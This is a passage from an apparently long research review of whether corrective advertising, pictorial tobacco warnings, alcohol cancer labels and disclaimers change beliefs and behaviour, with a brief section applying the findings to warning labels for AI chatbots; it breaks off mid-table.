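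Aikin, Betts and colleagues (2015), in *Correction of overstatement and omission in direct-to-consumer prescription drug advertising*, showed 1,057 people material about a fictitious asthma drug. A misleading commercial exaggerated how well the drug worked and left out some of its risks. A corrective commercial counteracted the exaggeration but was less effective at correcting the omission. This makes sense because viewers can correct an exaggeration by dropping a claim they remember, but to correct an omission they have to learn something new about a drug they have already begun to think of as safe.

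In a second experiment, Aikin, Southwell and colleagues (2017) showed 6,454 overweight or obese adults the same misleading commercial for an invented weight-loss drug (*Correction of misleading information in prescription drug television advertising*). They varied how closely the correction resembled the commercial and how long people waited before seeing the correction, with four levels of each. Corrections changed what people thought of the drug's benefits and risks and made them less interested in taking it. Visual similarity made no apparent difference. The delay mattered little, except that later corrections had a larger effect on people's memory of the benefits and risks.

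The FDA concludes that corrective advertising "appears to be a viable remedy" for some misinformation. That is fair for people who have watched the correction. But the drugs were fictitious, so nobody had taken them, heard a friend recommend them or spent years seeing their advertisements. The effects of the misleading weight-loss commercial also tended to fade on their own, so they are a poor model for a belief that a company has spent decades building.

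### Doan's and the beliefs that lingered

The central question in a case about Doan's, a brand of back-pain pills, was how long such a belief lasts after the advertising stops. From 1988 to 1996 its makers suggested in advertisements that Doan's relieved back pain better than other painkillers, a claim for which they had no scientific evidence. Anthony's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 1999 ruling, put the cost of the campaign at about $65 million and estimated that it had reached 80% to 90% of its intended audience 20 to 27 times a year. In 1992 a packet of Doan's cost 66% more than the same number of Tylenol pills.

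Six months after the last of these advertisements, a postal survey for the FTC's lawyers found that 77% of Doan's users thought it was better than other brands for back pain, as did 45% of people who had heard of Doan's but did not use it. An earlier survey, from 1987, had found that Doan's had a weak image, which suggests that the campaign created or at least strengthened the belief. Mazis, who had surveyed the Listerine campaign, gave expert evidence for the FTC's lawyers.

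Novartis, which by then owned Doan's, objected that the survey left out people who had never heard of the brand. Anthony answered that only people who know a product can hold a false belief about it. That is a good reason to leave out people who don't know the brand when deciding whether a correction is needed, but it means the 77% describes a small group. In one of the company's own surveys of people who treat back pain, only 8% used Doan's.

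The 77% in the FTC's survey also includes some ordinary brand loyalty, because people tend to think well of whatever they already take. In another of the company's surveys, 38% of Doan's users rated their brand more effective, compared with 23% of Advil users and 17% of Tylenol users, a lead of 15 to 21 points. The FTC's survey showed a similar lead for Doan's over another brand among people who used both. The advertising therefore probably added a false belief in far fewer than 77% of users, but still in a substantial share.

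The commissioners disagreed over whether this justified a correction, which depended on whether the belief was likely to last. Swindle (1999), in *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, dissented on this point and contrasted the case with Listerine's 51 years of advertising. The survey showed that the belief was common six months after the advertisements stopped, but there was no matching survey from the day they stopped, so nobody could tell how fast the belief was fading.

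The majority ordered a correction, and an appeals court upheld it. According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, Novartis had to say in its advertisements that Doan's is an effective pain reliever but that "there is no evidence" that it works better than other pain relievers for back pain. The requirement lasted for at least a year, and until the company had spent as much on advertising as in an average year of the old campaign, about $8 million. But the order exempted television and radio advertisements of 15 seconds or less. The Doan's television commercials had all been 15 seconds long, so Novartis could keep advertising on television without the correction if it kept to that length.

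The FTC's lawyers had asked for a different rule, under which the correction would have continued until surveys showed that the false belief had fallen to a set level. That rule would have required the company to measure whether its correction was working, which neither the Listerine order nor the Doan's order did.

### Side effects

American law does not allow the FTC to use corrections as punishment, so researchers also checked whether corrections weakened belief in true claims. Listerine does kill germs, although this has no effect on colds. Gurol and Sotnick review two experiments in which the correction also lowered belief that Listerine kills germs, and a third, by Mizerski, Allison and Calvert, in which it did not. People who had believed that Listerine cured colds by killing germs may have dropped both beliefs together.

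Gurol and Sotnick then tested other true claims on 108 students. They made a correction that denied that Listerine helps with colds and also said that it works on bad breath, minor cuts and insect bites. Belief in these true claims rose. On a scale from 1 to 16 that combined belief with importance, the score for the claim about minor cuts rose from 5.7 to 9.1 when the correction came from the company, and hardly changed among students who saw only unrelated advertisements. This shows that true claims can still persuade people when they appear beside a correction. The correction may still have made them less persuasive, but the study can't test this because no group saw the true claims without it.

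Armstrong, Franke and Russ (1982), in *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, analysed four waves of national telephone surveys from the Listerine campaign and found a small but statistically significant drop in the image of Listerine's maker. Gurol and Kaynak (1984), in *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, also found that corrective advertising affected company reputation in experiments in the United States and Canada.

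How a correction affects opinions of the brand and the advertiser depends on how people felt about the company beforehand. In an experiment in *Intended and Unintended Effects of Corrective Advertising on Beliefs and Evaluations* (Johar, 1996), people who already had a low opinion of the advertiser thought less of the brand after a correction, but no less of the advertiser. People who had liked the advertiser thought less of it but kept their opinion of the brand. A second experiment found that opinions of the brand changed partly because people's beliefs about it changed. Corrections may therefore do most to change the minds of people who already distrust the company. Those people are unlikely to be its regular customers, who in the Doan's survey were the most likely to hold the false belief.

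## Did court-ordered tobacco statements change what people believed?

America's cigarette companies had to correct decades of claims about the dangers of smoking, far more than the single claim Listerine's manufacturer had to correct. The Department of Justice sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had deceived the public for half a century. She ordered them to publish corrections on five topics: the diseases that smoking causes, the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine, the lack of any health benefit from "light" or "low-tar" cigarettes, the companies' manipulation of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine, and the harm from secondhand smoke (Croyle and Bloch, *An Important Moment in Tobacco Control*, 2017).

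The companies delayed the corrections for eleven years with appeals, partly over the wording. According to Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*, the original statements said that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public", followed by "Here is the truth". Both phrases were removed, much as "Contrary to prior advertising" was removed from Listerine's correction. The final statements begin by saying that a federal court has ordered the named companies to make them, then give short facts such as "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day."

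*The RICO Verdict and Corrective Statements*, by Matheny, Stevens and colleagues, reprints the full text of the statements, which still includes an admission that cigarette companies "intentionally designed cigarettes with enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction". The companies had to admit designing cigarettes this way, but they did not have to admit lying about it.

The statements ran in Sunday newspapers from 26 November 2017 to March 2018 and on network television for a year. The companies also had to put them on their websites by June 2018 and on leaflets attached to cigarette packs by November 2018. Signs did not appear in shops until 2023.

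### Tests before the campaign

Researchers tested draft statements years before the public saw any. *Can Corrective Ad Statements Based on U.S. v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (Tangari, Kees and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 390 adults, about half of them smokers, saw either no advertisement or one of three. All three carried text that health organisations had proposed to the court. One had no pictures, one showed smoking-related disease, and one showed a woman and a blue sky, the kind of distracting image the health organisations expected the companies to choose.

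Participants then rated a series of claims from 1 to 7, where 7 was the strongest agreement with the court's position. The table gives the averages for smokers. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the remaining gap to 7 the plain-text advertisement closed.

| Smokers' belief | No advertisement | Plain-text advertisement | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cigarettes are no safer | 5.09 | 5.84 | 39% |
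| Companies manipulate nicotine | 4.81 | 5.65 | 38% |
| Companies deceive consumers | 4.06 | 4.99 | 32% |
| Smoking causes disease | 5.41 | 5.83 | 26% |
| Secondhand smoke is harmful | 4.56 | 5.08 | 21% |
| Smoking is addictive | 6.01 | 6.14 | 13% |

Each group contained only about 50 smokers, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the text clearly improved people's beliefs about light cigarettes and nicotine more than their belief that smoking is addictive, which most already held. The pictures made little difference to beliefs, and even the woman and the blue sky didn't make them less accurate. This may be because the researchers had asked everyone to read the advertisement carefully.

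These gains might not have lasted long. In *Correcting Over 50 Years of Tobacco Industry Misinformation* (2011), Smith, Bansal-Travers and colleagues showed each of 239 adult smokers one of five versions of the statements. Philip Morris, the Justice Department and the health organisations had each proposed one version, and the researchers had made two more with pictures. All five corrected some misperceptions, but the effects were not large, and within a week beliefs had moved back towards their starting level.

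Participants found the Justice Department's and the health organisations' versions more persuasive than Philip Morris's, yet even Philip Morris's text corrected some beliefs. The long fight over wording may therefore have mattered less to beliefs than either side assumed, though the wording may have had more effect on quitting. Timberlake and Pechmann's *Broadcast reach and self-reported exposure to court-ordered corrective statements on cigarette harms* describes a 2019 experiment by Lee, Sanders-Jackson and Tan that used the final text. Reading it made smokers more likely to say they intended to quit, and versions with personal testimonies and references to the industry's deception had a larger effect.

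The Justice Department also asked the National Cancer Institute to check whether any of the proposed wording might backfire. According to Croyle and Bloch, Kelly Blake led that work in 2010 and 2011 and filed it as an expert report, but the court did not rely on it. Matheny and colleagues report that participants in Blake's research found some of the information "shocking". A direct admission that the companies had misled the public about addiction made people feel especially negative towards them, but this reaction is not a sign that the correction backfired.

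### Who saw the statements

In early 2018, a national survey asked 3,484 adults whether they had seen the newspaper or television statements in the past six months. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 40.6% of adults and 50.5% of smokers had. By comparison, the government campaign Tips from Former Smokers had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months.

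Exposure was lower in some of the groups most at risk. It was 34.5% among people with no education beyond high school, 37.5% among those with household incomes below $35,000 and 37.4% among adults under 35. Only the education gap is well established, because the differences by age and income were small enough to be chance once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

People can misremember what they have seen, but television ratings give a similar figure. Timberlake and Pechmann estimate that 43.5% of television-viewing households had at least one chance to see a statement between late November 2017 and the end of April 2018. Those households had an average of 3.5 chances each, or 0.68 a month. The estimate is rough because it adds up the audiences of 32 programmes as if no household watched more than one of them. But only a large error would bring exposure up to the level the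 US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, which is 10 to 12 exposures over four months. At 0.68 a month, these households had fewer than three chances in that time.

A separate analysis, *Exposure and reach of the US court-mandated corrective statements advertising campaign* (Kostygina, Szczypka and colleagues, 2019), estimated household exposure at 0.56 television advertisements a month. It also found little discussion of the campaign on Twitter, and about 60% of the tweets it collected appeared in the first week.

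Reported exposure varied even more by topic than by audience. In the 2018 and 2019 surveys combined, 34.8% of adults reported seeing the statement about the diseases that smoking causes, but only 14.0% reported seeing the one about light cigarettes and 10.1% the one about nicotine delivery, the two lowest figures. Yet the draft text had changed smokers' beliefs the most on those two topics. Memory may explain part of the difference in reported exposure, since a familiar warning about cancer is easier to recall than an unfamiliar one about cigarette filters.

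By 2019 the share of smokers who reported seeing a statement had risen to 64.3%, while the share of non-smokers stayed at 39%. The leaflets in cigarette packs may explain this, since only smokers would normally see them. However, the 2019 survey asked about the previous twelve months instead of six, which may also have raised the figure for smokers.

### Beliefs during the campaign

Berry, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of Corrective Advertising*, followed 470 smokers and non-smokers and found that the court-ordered campaign did not change the beliefs it targeted in either group. Smokers still had weaker beliefs than non-smokers about the health effects of smoking, secondhand smoke and the tobacco companies' deceptiveness. Simpson and Burton (2022), in *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation*, report that the 2020 study's online surveys took place in November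 2017, as the campaign began, and in June 2018. Only 20% of participants reported seeing any of the statements, and even their beliefs did not change measurably.

This is the most direct evidence on the campaign's effect, but the study was small. If 20% of the 470 people saw the statements, the study compared about 94 people who saw them with 376 who did not. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The study would probably have detected a lasting gain as large as the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracín found for corrections of science misinformation. It could easily have missed a gain of 0.1, which would still matter across a whole country. Some people who said they had seen the statements may have been mistaken, which would make any real effect harder to find.

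The evidence that the statements affected plans to quit is weaker. In the 2019 survey, smokers who had seen statements on more than one topic had about twice the odds of intending to quit within six months as smokers who had seen none (an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 4.34). They were not significantly more likely to have tried to quit in the past year. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues measured everything at one time, so the link could exist because smokers who already wanted to quit paid more attention to the statements.

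### Why the laboratory gains did not carry over

Low reach is enough to explain why average beliefs stayed flat. If a fifth of people saw the statements and each gained 0.39 standard deviations, the average across everyone would rise by only 0.08. But low reach cannot explain why the people who saw the statements also seem not to have changed their beliefs.

Forgetting is a more likely explanation among the households that television reached. They had a chance to see a statement about once every six weeks, while the gains in Smith and colleagues' experiment faded within a week of a careful reading. More frequent advertising might have sustained the gains, but the campaign never tried it.

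Simpson and Burton also report that researchers complained the advertisements were dull blocks of text. In the experiments, plain text changed beliefs about as much as text with pictures, but participants had to look at it. Smith and colleagues found that an emotive picture caught people's attention fastest and that people remembered that version better. The plain format probably didn't make the statements much less believable, but it may well have made them easier to ignore.

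The eleven-year delay could have weakened the statements' effect. The appeals removed the bluntest wording, and younger people moved from broadcast television to streaming services that did not carry the statements. Other anti-smoking campaigns also had more time to teach the public the same facts. Nobody can tell how much any of this mattered, because there was no earlier campaign for comparison.

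The researchers also suspected that beliefs were already too close to the correct answer to improve much. This is convincing for addictiveness, where even smokers who saw no advertisement averaged 6.01 out of 7, but much less so for secondhand smoke, where they averaged 4.56. People can also agree that smoking is harmful without knowing particular facts about it. Timberlake and Pechmann note that about two-thirds of the participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment did not initially know that secondhand smoke is associated with heart disease.

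Finally, smokers may have distrusted the statements because believing them would mean admitting that the companies had fooled them. The experiment by Tangari and colleagues gives little support to this idea, since smokers' beliefs improved at least as much as non-smokers'.

Distrust of the companies is harder to assess. In May 2017, Matheny and colleagues surveyed 2,010 adults, and only 9% thought that tobacco companies were taking responsibility for the harm smoking causes. A randomly chosen half read the final statements and a list of the court's findings before giving their opinions. Of these participants, 24% agreed that lawmakers should trust tobacco companies as much as other companies, compared with 32% of the rest. Reading about the fraud therefore lowered trust in the companies, but it did not significantly change overall attitudes to their political influence.

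People who distrust a company can still believe it when it admits something against its own interest, especially if a court dictated the words. In the Listerine experiment, a company spokesman was about as effective at correcting beliefs as a spokesman for the regulator. None of the tobacco experiments described here varied only the speaker, so we can't tell from them whether distrust weakened the message.

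The data therefore show that reach was low and that a ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation. They can't separate the effects of infrequent exposure, dull design, delay and distrust, because the whole country got much the same campaign at the same time. Running different versions in different cities' newspapers would have helped to separate some of these effects.

### The shop signs

The last of the corrections were store signs about the health effects and addictiveness of smoking, which a court ordered in December 2022. They hung in about 200,000 stores, two-thirds of the country's tobacco retailers, from October 2023 to June 2025, according to the American Cancer Society's *Corrective Statements*.

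Most shops seem to have complied. *Examining the implementation of court-ordered cigarette 'corrective statements'* (2026) reports on visits to 627 shops in New York City and New Jersey that had to display the signs, and 92.2% did. Only 6.1% of the signs examined were blocked from view. Shops in the areas with the highest share of Black residents were somewhat less likely to display the signs (88.6%) than shops in the areas with the lowest (96.4%).

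Customers noticed the signs much less reliably. *Self-reported exposure and reactions to cigarette corrective statements at the point-of-sale* (2026) reports a national survey from late 2024, in which 26.2% of adult smokers and 18.4% of people aged 15 to 20 said they had seen one in the past year. Many more said they had seen tobacco advertisements in shops (84.0% and 74.3%). Competition from these advertisements may help explain why customers missed the signs.

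Another national survey from the same year produced much higher figures. In *Point-of-sale, court-ordered, cigarette-related corrective statements* (2026), 52.9% of smokers and 36.5% of all adults reported seeing the signs. The survey that found 26.2% showed people pictures of the signs first, so some people who said yes in the survey with the higher figures may have been remembering a different notice. If so, the 2018 exposure figures could be too high for the same reason.

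The two surveys also found different levels of trust among people who had seen the signs. In one, 53.6% of adults trusted the information. In the other, 80.2% of smokers and 88.7% of young people did. More than half of the people who noticed the signs therefore seem to have believed them, which makes distrust a less likely reason for failure.

None of these three studies measured whether the signs changed beliefs about smoking. In the survey with the higher exposure figure, 41.1% of smokers who had seen the signs said they had thought about quitting, but the survey had no comparison group, and many smokers think about quitting anyway. CSP Daily News reported that shops could take the signs down from 1 July 2025, so it is too late to start a study that measures people's beliefs before and after they see the signs.

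## Do warning labels change beliefs or only behaviour?

Households that the court-ordered tobacco statements reached on television had less than one chance a month to see them. But a pack-a-day smoker may see the warning on the cigarette pack 20 times a day, or about 600 times a month. Research on pack warnings therefore shows what a required message can do when people actually see it.

Most of this research compares picture warnings, such as a photograph of diseased lungs, with text-only warnings. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. The table gives its main results in standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the middle one, assuming scores follow a bell curve, and shows the percentage of people who saw pictures who scored higher than the average person who saw only text. A value of 50% means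 the pictures made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of pictures compared with text | Share scoring above the average text reader |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the warning's content | 1.70 | 96% |
| Attention | 0.79 | 79% |
| Fear, disgust and similar emotions | 0.54 | 71% |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 | 71% |
| Irritation at the warning | 0.50 | 69% |
| Finding the warning believable | 0.15 | 56% |
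| Perceived likelihood of harm | 0.02 | 51% |
| Memory of the text | −0.03 | 49% |

Pictorial cigarette warnings upset and annoyed people and made them more inclined to quit, but did not make them think smoking was more likely to harm them. This lack of effect on perceived likelihood of harm is well established. Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020), in *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs*, updated the analysis and found an effect of 0.03 among 20,772 people.

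In most of the experiments in the first analysis, people saw each warning once and answered questions immediately afterwards. None of the experiments put the warnings on smokers' own packs, and only one measured whether people smoked less.

### Four weeks with a picture on the pack

*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. Each week the smokers brought in eight days' worth of cigarettes, and staff stuck labels on the packs. For four weeks, 1,071 smokers had picture warnings covering the top half of the front and back, and 1,078 had the usual American text warnings on the side. The pictures came from a set that the FDA had proposed and an appeals court had blocked.

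In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. But both groups rated their likelihood of harm from smoking at 3.4 out of 5. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.10 points, so the pictures changed this belief very little, if at all.

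The laboratory experiments predicted the trial's effect on negative emotions better than its effect on intentions to quit. Dividing the trial's differences by their standard deviations gives an effect of about 0.58 on negative emotions, close to the laboratory figure of 0.54, but only about 0.15 on intentions to quit, less than a third of the laboratory figure. People seem to find a gruesome picture just as unpleasant on their own pack, but it changes their plans to quit less than a one-off experiment suggests.

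The trial has some weaknesses. Smokers reported their own attempts to quit, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in quitting. The picture warnings were larger, more prominent and differently worded than the text warnings, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pictures themselves.

Other trials found conflicting effects on behaviour. In *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, about 40% of people who saw picture warnings tried to quit, compared with about 30% of those who saw text warnings or none. But in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) gave picture warnings for three months to daily smokers who were not ready to quit. These smokers thought more about quitting, but they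 didn't quit more often or smoke less. Picture warnings may mainly affect people who are already considering quitting.

### Why people act without changing their minds

*Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) used data from the four-week trial to examine why the pictures led more smokers to try to quit. It traced the effect through attention, unpleasant feelings, conversations, thoughts about the harms and intentions to quit, but not through changes in perceived risk. Smokers who tried to avoid looking at the warnings were more likely to try to quit, which suggests that avoidance can be a sign that a warning is working.

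After a few weeks of seeing a picture warning on cigarette packs, a smoker may try to quit while giving the same answer as before to a survey question about cancer. The smoker may have agreed for twenty years that smoking causes lung cancer but rarely thought about it. The picture brings the fact to mind just as the smoker reaches for a cigarette, and makes it unpleasant to ignore. It can also start conversations with friends. Smokers in the picture group had 1.8 conversations about the warning in the final week, compared with 1.2 in the text group, and they also talked more about quitting. *Social Interactions Sparked by Pictorial Warnings on Cigarette Packs* (Hall, Peebles and colleagues, 2015) reports two small pilot studies in which nearly all the smokers talked to somebody about the warnings.

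This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the pictures increased attempts to quit. The researchers could randomly assign the labels, but not how much smokers worried or whether they talked about the warnings. Smokers who were about to quit anyway may have been more likely to talk about them.

It's also unclear why perceived risk didn't rise. Noar and colleagues consider several explanations in their 2020 paper. One is that warnings typically tell smokers that smoking causes a disease but not how likely they are to get it, which gives them little reason to revise their estimate. Another is that fear raises perceived risk while irritation lowers it, and the two cancel out. Text warnings may also raise perceived risk as much as pictures do, in which case comparing the two would show no difference even if both worked. Smokers' average ratings were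 well below the top of the scale, so their estimates had room to rise.

### Facts that people didn't know

In these studies, labels hardly change people's belief that smoking will probably harm them personally, but they do better at teaching facts about smoking. *The impact of strengthening cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Francis and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 32 studies of countries that introduced larger, clearer or pictorial warnings. All 12 studies that measured knowledge found that it rose. The average share of people who knew about a given health effect rose from 49% to 54%, and from 31% to 41% for effects newly added to the labels. The pooled estimates, which weight the studies differently, show gains of 4 and 7 percentage points.

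New facts had an advantage partly because fewer people already knew them. Based on the pooled gains, about 8% of the people who didn't know a fact learned it (4 out of 51), compared with 10% for the new facts (7 out of 69). But the 8% figure also covers the new facts, so this comparison probably understates how much novelty helps.

Studies of particular warnings found similar results. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* describes a study in which the share of Australian smokers who knew that smoking causes blindness rose after a warning about it appeared. *Influence of Health Warnings on Beliefs about the Health Effects* reports an experiment in four Asian countries in which picture warnings about specific diseases increased knowledge most when the disease was less well known.

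When people already know the facts, a label has little to correct. In *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, Marlboro smokers judged eight statements about their own cigarettes before the experiment changed their packs. On average they got six right and 0.3 wrong, and were unsure about the rest. Around a third were unsure about tar, and about one in seven about cancer. These smokers were unsure of some facts but held very few misbeliefs, and informing people who are unsure is probably easier than changing a belief that a company has spent decades advertising.

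The national studies can't prove that the labels caused the changes, because most had no comparison country and governments often raised tobacco taxes or banned smoking in public places at about the same time. This is a bigger problem for smoking rates than for knowledge, since a tax increase gives people a reason to smoke less but doesn't teach them that smoking causes blindness.

### The cancer label in Yukon

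Many fewer people know that alcohol can cause cancer. Only about 25% of participants in a labelling experiment in Yukon, Canada, knew this beforehand, according to *Improving Knowledge that Alcohol Can Cause Cancer is Associated with Consumer Support*. The researchers designed a bright yellow label with a red border that named breast and colon cancer. They planned to rotate it for eight months with two other labels, one showing Canada's drinking guidelines and one showing the number of standard drinks in the container. Whitehorse, the capital, had only one government liquor store, so almost everyone in the city who bought alcohol to take home would see the labels.

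The labels went on sale on 20 November 2017 and stopped on 19 December, after Canada's alcohol producers objected (dates from *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry*). The producers claimed that Yukon had no authority to add the labels, that the study violated their freedom of expression and that the messages were false and defamatory. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review of the research, reports that none of these claims was considered to have legal merit. The government still refused to resume the study unless the cancer label was dropped. By then, staff had put about 47,000 cancer labels on bottles and cans.

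In *Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers* (2020), Hobin, Weerasinghe and colleagues surveyed customers in Whitehorse and in Yellowknife, a city without the new labels. They did this before the experiment and again two months after the cancer label stopped.

| Change in the share of participants | Whitehorse | Yellowknife |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a cancer warning without a prompt | +24.2 points | +0.6 points |
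| Recalled it when shown a list of messages | +35.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Knew that alcohol can cause cancer | +12.1 points | +11.6 points |

People clearly noticed the label. The paper also concludes that the label increased knowledge, but the data don't support this. Knowledge rose almost as much in the city without the label. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.5, which is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

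One possible reason is that people in Yellowknife heard the message anyway, because Canadian news media covered the dispute. If so, more people may have learned about the cancer risk from coverage of the producers' objection than from the label. Another is that many participants took the survey more than once, and a question about whether alcohol causes breast cancer is itself a hint. The label was also tested for only a month, and the planned radio advertisements and shop displays never ran. The experiment shows that people can remember a warning without measurably learning from it, but it's not good evidence that a cancer label would fail if it stayed on bottles for years.

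*Alcohol Health Warning Labels* reports that alcohol sales in Yukon also fell while the labels were in use. The cancer label can't have caused the whole drop, because it appeared for only a month, while the label with the drinking guidelines returned in April 2018 and ran until the end of July.

### Sugary drinks

Warnings on sugary drinks seem to change both beliefs and choices, at least in experiments. Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, pooled experiments comparing such warnings with control conditions. *The impact of pictorial health warnings on purchases of sugary drinks*, which reports a later trial, summarises this and other meta-analyses as finding that people who saw warnings chose fewer sugary drinks, thought them less healthy and were less inclined to drink them.

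The sugary-drink warnings may have changed beliefs partly because those studies compared a warning with a control condition, whereas the cigarette studies mostly compared one warning with another. People may also have had more to learn about sugary drinks than about cigarettes. But most of the experiments were online surveys in which people made hypothetical choices, and the results for intentions to quit smoking suggest that effects could be much smaller in shops.

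### Size, pictures and wear-out

People get used to warnings. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review, describes a study of smokers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom in which pack warnings became less effective over time in all three countries. Australia rotated two sets of warnings, the usual remedy, but this didn't seem to slow the decline. Large warnings may lose their effect more slowly, and the researchers thought size might matter more than whether a warning had a picture. In another study in the review, picture warnings lost their effect faster than text warnings but still worked better throughout.

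Rotating warnings may be more useful for teaching several facts, but people apparently forget some of what a label taught them once it's gone. Noar and colleagues found a few cases in which knowledge of a health effect fell after new warnings appeared, sometimes because only the older ones had mentioned it.

Pictures work best when they show the harm that the text names. Upsetting pictures unrelated to smoking were ineffective in an experiment that Noar and colleagues cite in their 2020 paper, so disgusting people is not enough. Leaflets inside the pack can also draw attention. In *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels*, a two-week trial with 356 smokers, the odds of noticing the labelling more often rose by a factor of 3.5 with leaflets giving advice about quitting, and by a factor of 2.5 with large picture warnings. Novelty may have helped the leaflets, since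 American cigarette packs don't normally contain them.

Labels can also show people what to do next. After Australia introduced picture warnings with a more prominent telephone number for help with quitting smoking, calls rose from 84,422 in 2005 to 164,850 in 2006. A media campaign ran at the same time, so the labels may not account for all of the increase.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

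Cigarettes are easy to label because their main hazards are the same in every pack, researchers have measured them for decades, and a warning written today will still be true in ten years. The reliability of a general-purpose AI model, however, depends on the task and the version. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of cookery questions and 76% of questions about drug interactions correctly. A label giving the average of 87% would understate its accuracy on cookery by 11 points and overstate its accuracy on drug interactions, where mistakes matter more, by the same amount.

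Cigarette warnings can also succeed without teaching smokers anything, because almost any smoker benefits from smoking less. A picture that only makes smokers uneasy still encourages them to cut down. But unease about a chatbot can make people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a label that changed behaviour without improving beliefs would probably be much less useful for AI than for tobacco.

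Some facts about AI have stayed true from one version to the next, which makes them more like the facts on a cigarette pack. For example, a chatbot can give a false answer as confidently as a true one. People would probably learn more from a fact they don't already know, such as how a chatbot produces its answers, which most Americans get wrong. A warning about one measured weakness would also be closer to a cigarette warning than a general notice that AI makes mistakes. But someone would have to keep it up to date, and there is no obvious picture to illustrate a wrong answer.

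Wear-out could also be worse for AI warnings, because a heavy user might see the same one under a chat box dozens of times a day, usually beside an answer that turns out to be fine. A regulator checking whether the warning still worked would have to measure discernment, which is harder than counting attempts to quit smoking.

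## Why do standard disclaimers and long disclosures often fail?

Many mandated disclosures are long and easy to skip, unlike the warning on a cigarette pack, which smokers can hardly avoid and can read in seconds. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) argued that disclosures fail mainly because most people don't read them, and those who do often can't work out what the facts mean for their own decision. Schneider and Ben-Shahar also put some of the blame on the politics that produce disclosures and the incentives of the companies that write them.

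People often have good reason not to read disclosures. The iTunes terms ran to 15,000 words, which would take an hour to read at 250 words a minute, for a song that cost 99 cents, according to Whalen. Disclosures also compete for readers' time. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, recounts their imaginary day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure. This person pauses the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial, then has more fine print to study over breakfast. Each notice might be worth reading by itself, so a regulator who judges them one at a time can easily overlook their combined burden.

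### How many people open the terms

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

If two shoppers in 1,000 open the licence, even a perfectly written correction on page nine would reach at most those two. Such a small group also gives the company little reason to make its terms fair, since it would lose at most 0.2% of its sales if they all decided not to buy. This weakens the argument, made by some economists, that a few careful readers protect everybody else because a company with unfair terms would lose their business.

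A more prominent link to the licence probably wouldn't help much, because opening it already takes little effort. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle is reading and understanding it.

### A warning that people already agree with

Many disclaimers fail even when they are short. The best-studied example is in advertisements for mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and bonds. Funds often advertise high past returns, although funds that beat their rivals generally don't keep doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires these advertisements to carry a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results.

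*Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) found the SEC's warning completely ineffective. The participants were more than 500 students at two universities, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*. Each student saw one version of an advertisement for a fictional fund, based on a real advertisement from Money magazine. The versions differed in the strength and prominence of the warning, and one had no warning. Students who saw the SEC's warning were no less optimistic about the fund's future returns, and no less willing to invest, than students who saw no warning.

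A stronger warning worked much better, although some students were still interested in the fund. The warning said not to expect the performance to continue, because funds that outperform their rivals generally don't do so again and strong results are often due to chance.

Taha (2019) suggests in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs* that the SEC's wording may even support the false belief, because saying that past performance doesn't "guarantee" future results can imply that it predicts them fairly well.

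In *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021), 167 people were shown advertisements for two funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other's had no pattern. People preferred the rising fund more strongly after longer runs, with an average preference of 5.60 out of 9 after 4 quarters and 7.04 after 11. The SEC's disclaimer made no difference to this effect, although 81.4% of the people who were shown it recognised it afterwards, compared with 7.3% of those who were not.

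The researchers then asked everyone what the disclaimer meant. The table shows how strongly people agreed with four interpretations, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| "Past performance does not guarantee future results" means that... | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| past performance is a helpful but uncertain guide | 7.02 |
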